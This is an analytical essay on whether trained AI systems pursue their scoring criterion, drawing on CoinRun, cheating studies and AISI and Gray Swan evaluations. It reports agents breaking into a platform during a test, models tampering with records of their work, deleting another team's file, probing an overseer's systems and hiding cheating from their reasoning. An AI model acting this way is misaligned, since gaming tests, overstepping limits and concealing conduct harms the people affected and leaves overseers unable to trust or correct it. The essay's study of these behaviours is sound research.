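The CoinRun network fits the prediction that trained systems won't adopt the outer criterion as a goal, because it ran past the coin, the only thing that earned it a reward. But the network had no concept of reward, just as a jewel beetle has no concept of fitness, so it provides little evidence about systems that understand what they are selected for. Language models have learned that developers train and score them. When a model cheats, it produces what the scorer counts instead of what the developers wanted. This looks like the opposite of the human case. People pursue sex even when it won't produce children, whereas a person who behaved like the model would lose interest in sex and seek to donate to sperm banks.

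In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They acted on their beliefs about the scoring, as we would expect of systems whose goal is a high score.

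This is the best evidence against the prediction, but it has another possible explanation. The agents were taking a test, and reward in the technical sense exists only in training, so a high score would not have led to any. Passing tests had presumably gone along with reward during training, so it would be a proxy too, though one very close to the criterion. Some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. The incident counts against the idea that AIs will be as indifferent to their criterion as people are to fitness, but it can't show whether the agents wanted reward itself or something that usually came with it.

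Learning about genetic fitness has done little to change what people want. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how much language models change their behaviour when told what a task is really for. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. Without those instructions, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

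Cheating fell by about three quarters, which suggests that much of it came from models assuming that anything not forbidden was allowed, rather than from a fixed desire to pass. But the warning also changed what counted as a pass, so a model that wanted only a high score would have had a reason to obey it. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. Models also switched from searching the web for answers to probing the software that ran the test. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether any of the models pursued the score for its own sake.

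### Do more capable models cheat more?

The prediction about ability has the least support. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. Every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than the others. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

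A larger comparison appeared in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a security company, gives the share of runs in which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was using. The rates varied enormously:

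| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models available, had some of the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that greater ability alone does not widen the gap. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But margins of this size could not explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table.

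These figures are evidence against the prediction, but they don't refute it. The companies with the strongest models may also work hardest to prevent cheating, which would hide any effect of ability. Some models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. The comparison with evolution does not explain a nearly eightyfold difference between systems that all learned by gradient descent. Differences in training data, rewards and safety training are much more likely causes.

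AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they cheat no more often. In one of its tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, though it did no damage.

Researchers could also miss more of the cheating. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A fall in detected cheating might therefore partly reflect better concealment.

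A fairer test of the prediction would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same rewards, then compare how often each departs from its task in new conditions. CoinRun would be an easy place to start, since researchers can control both the size of the network and the position of the coin.
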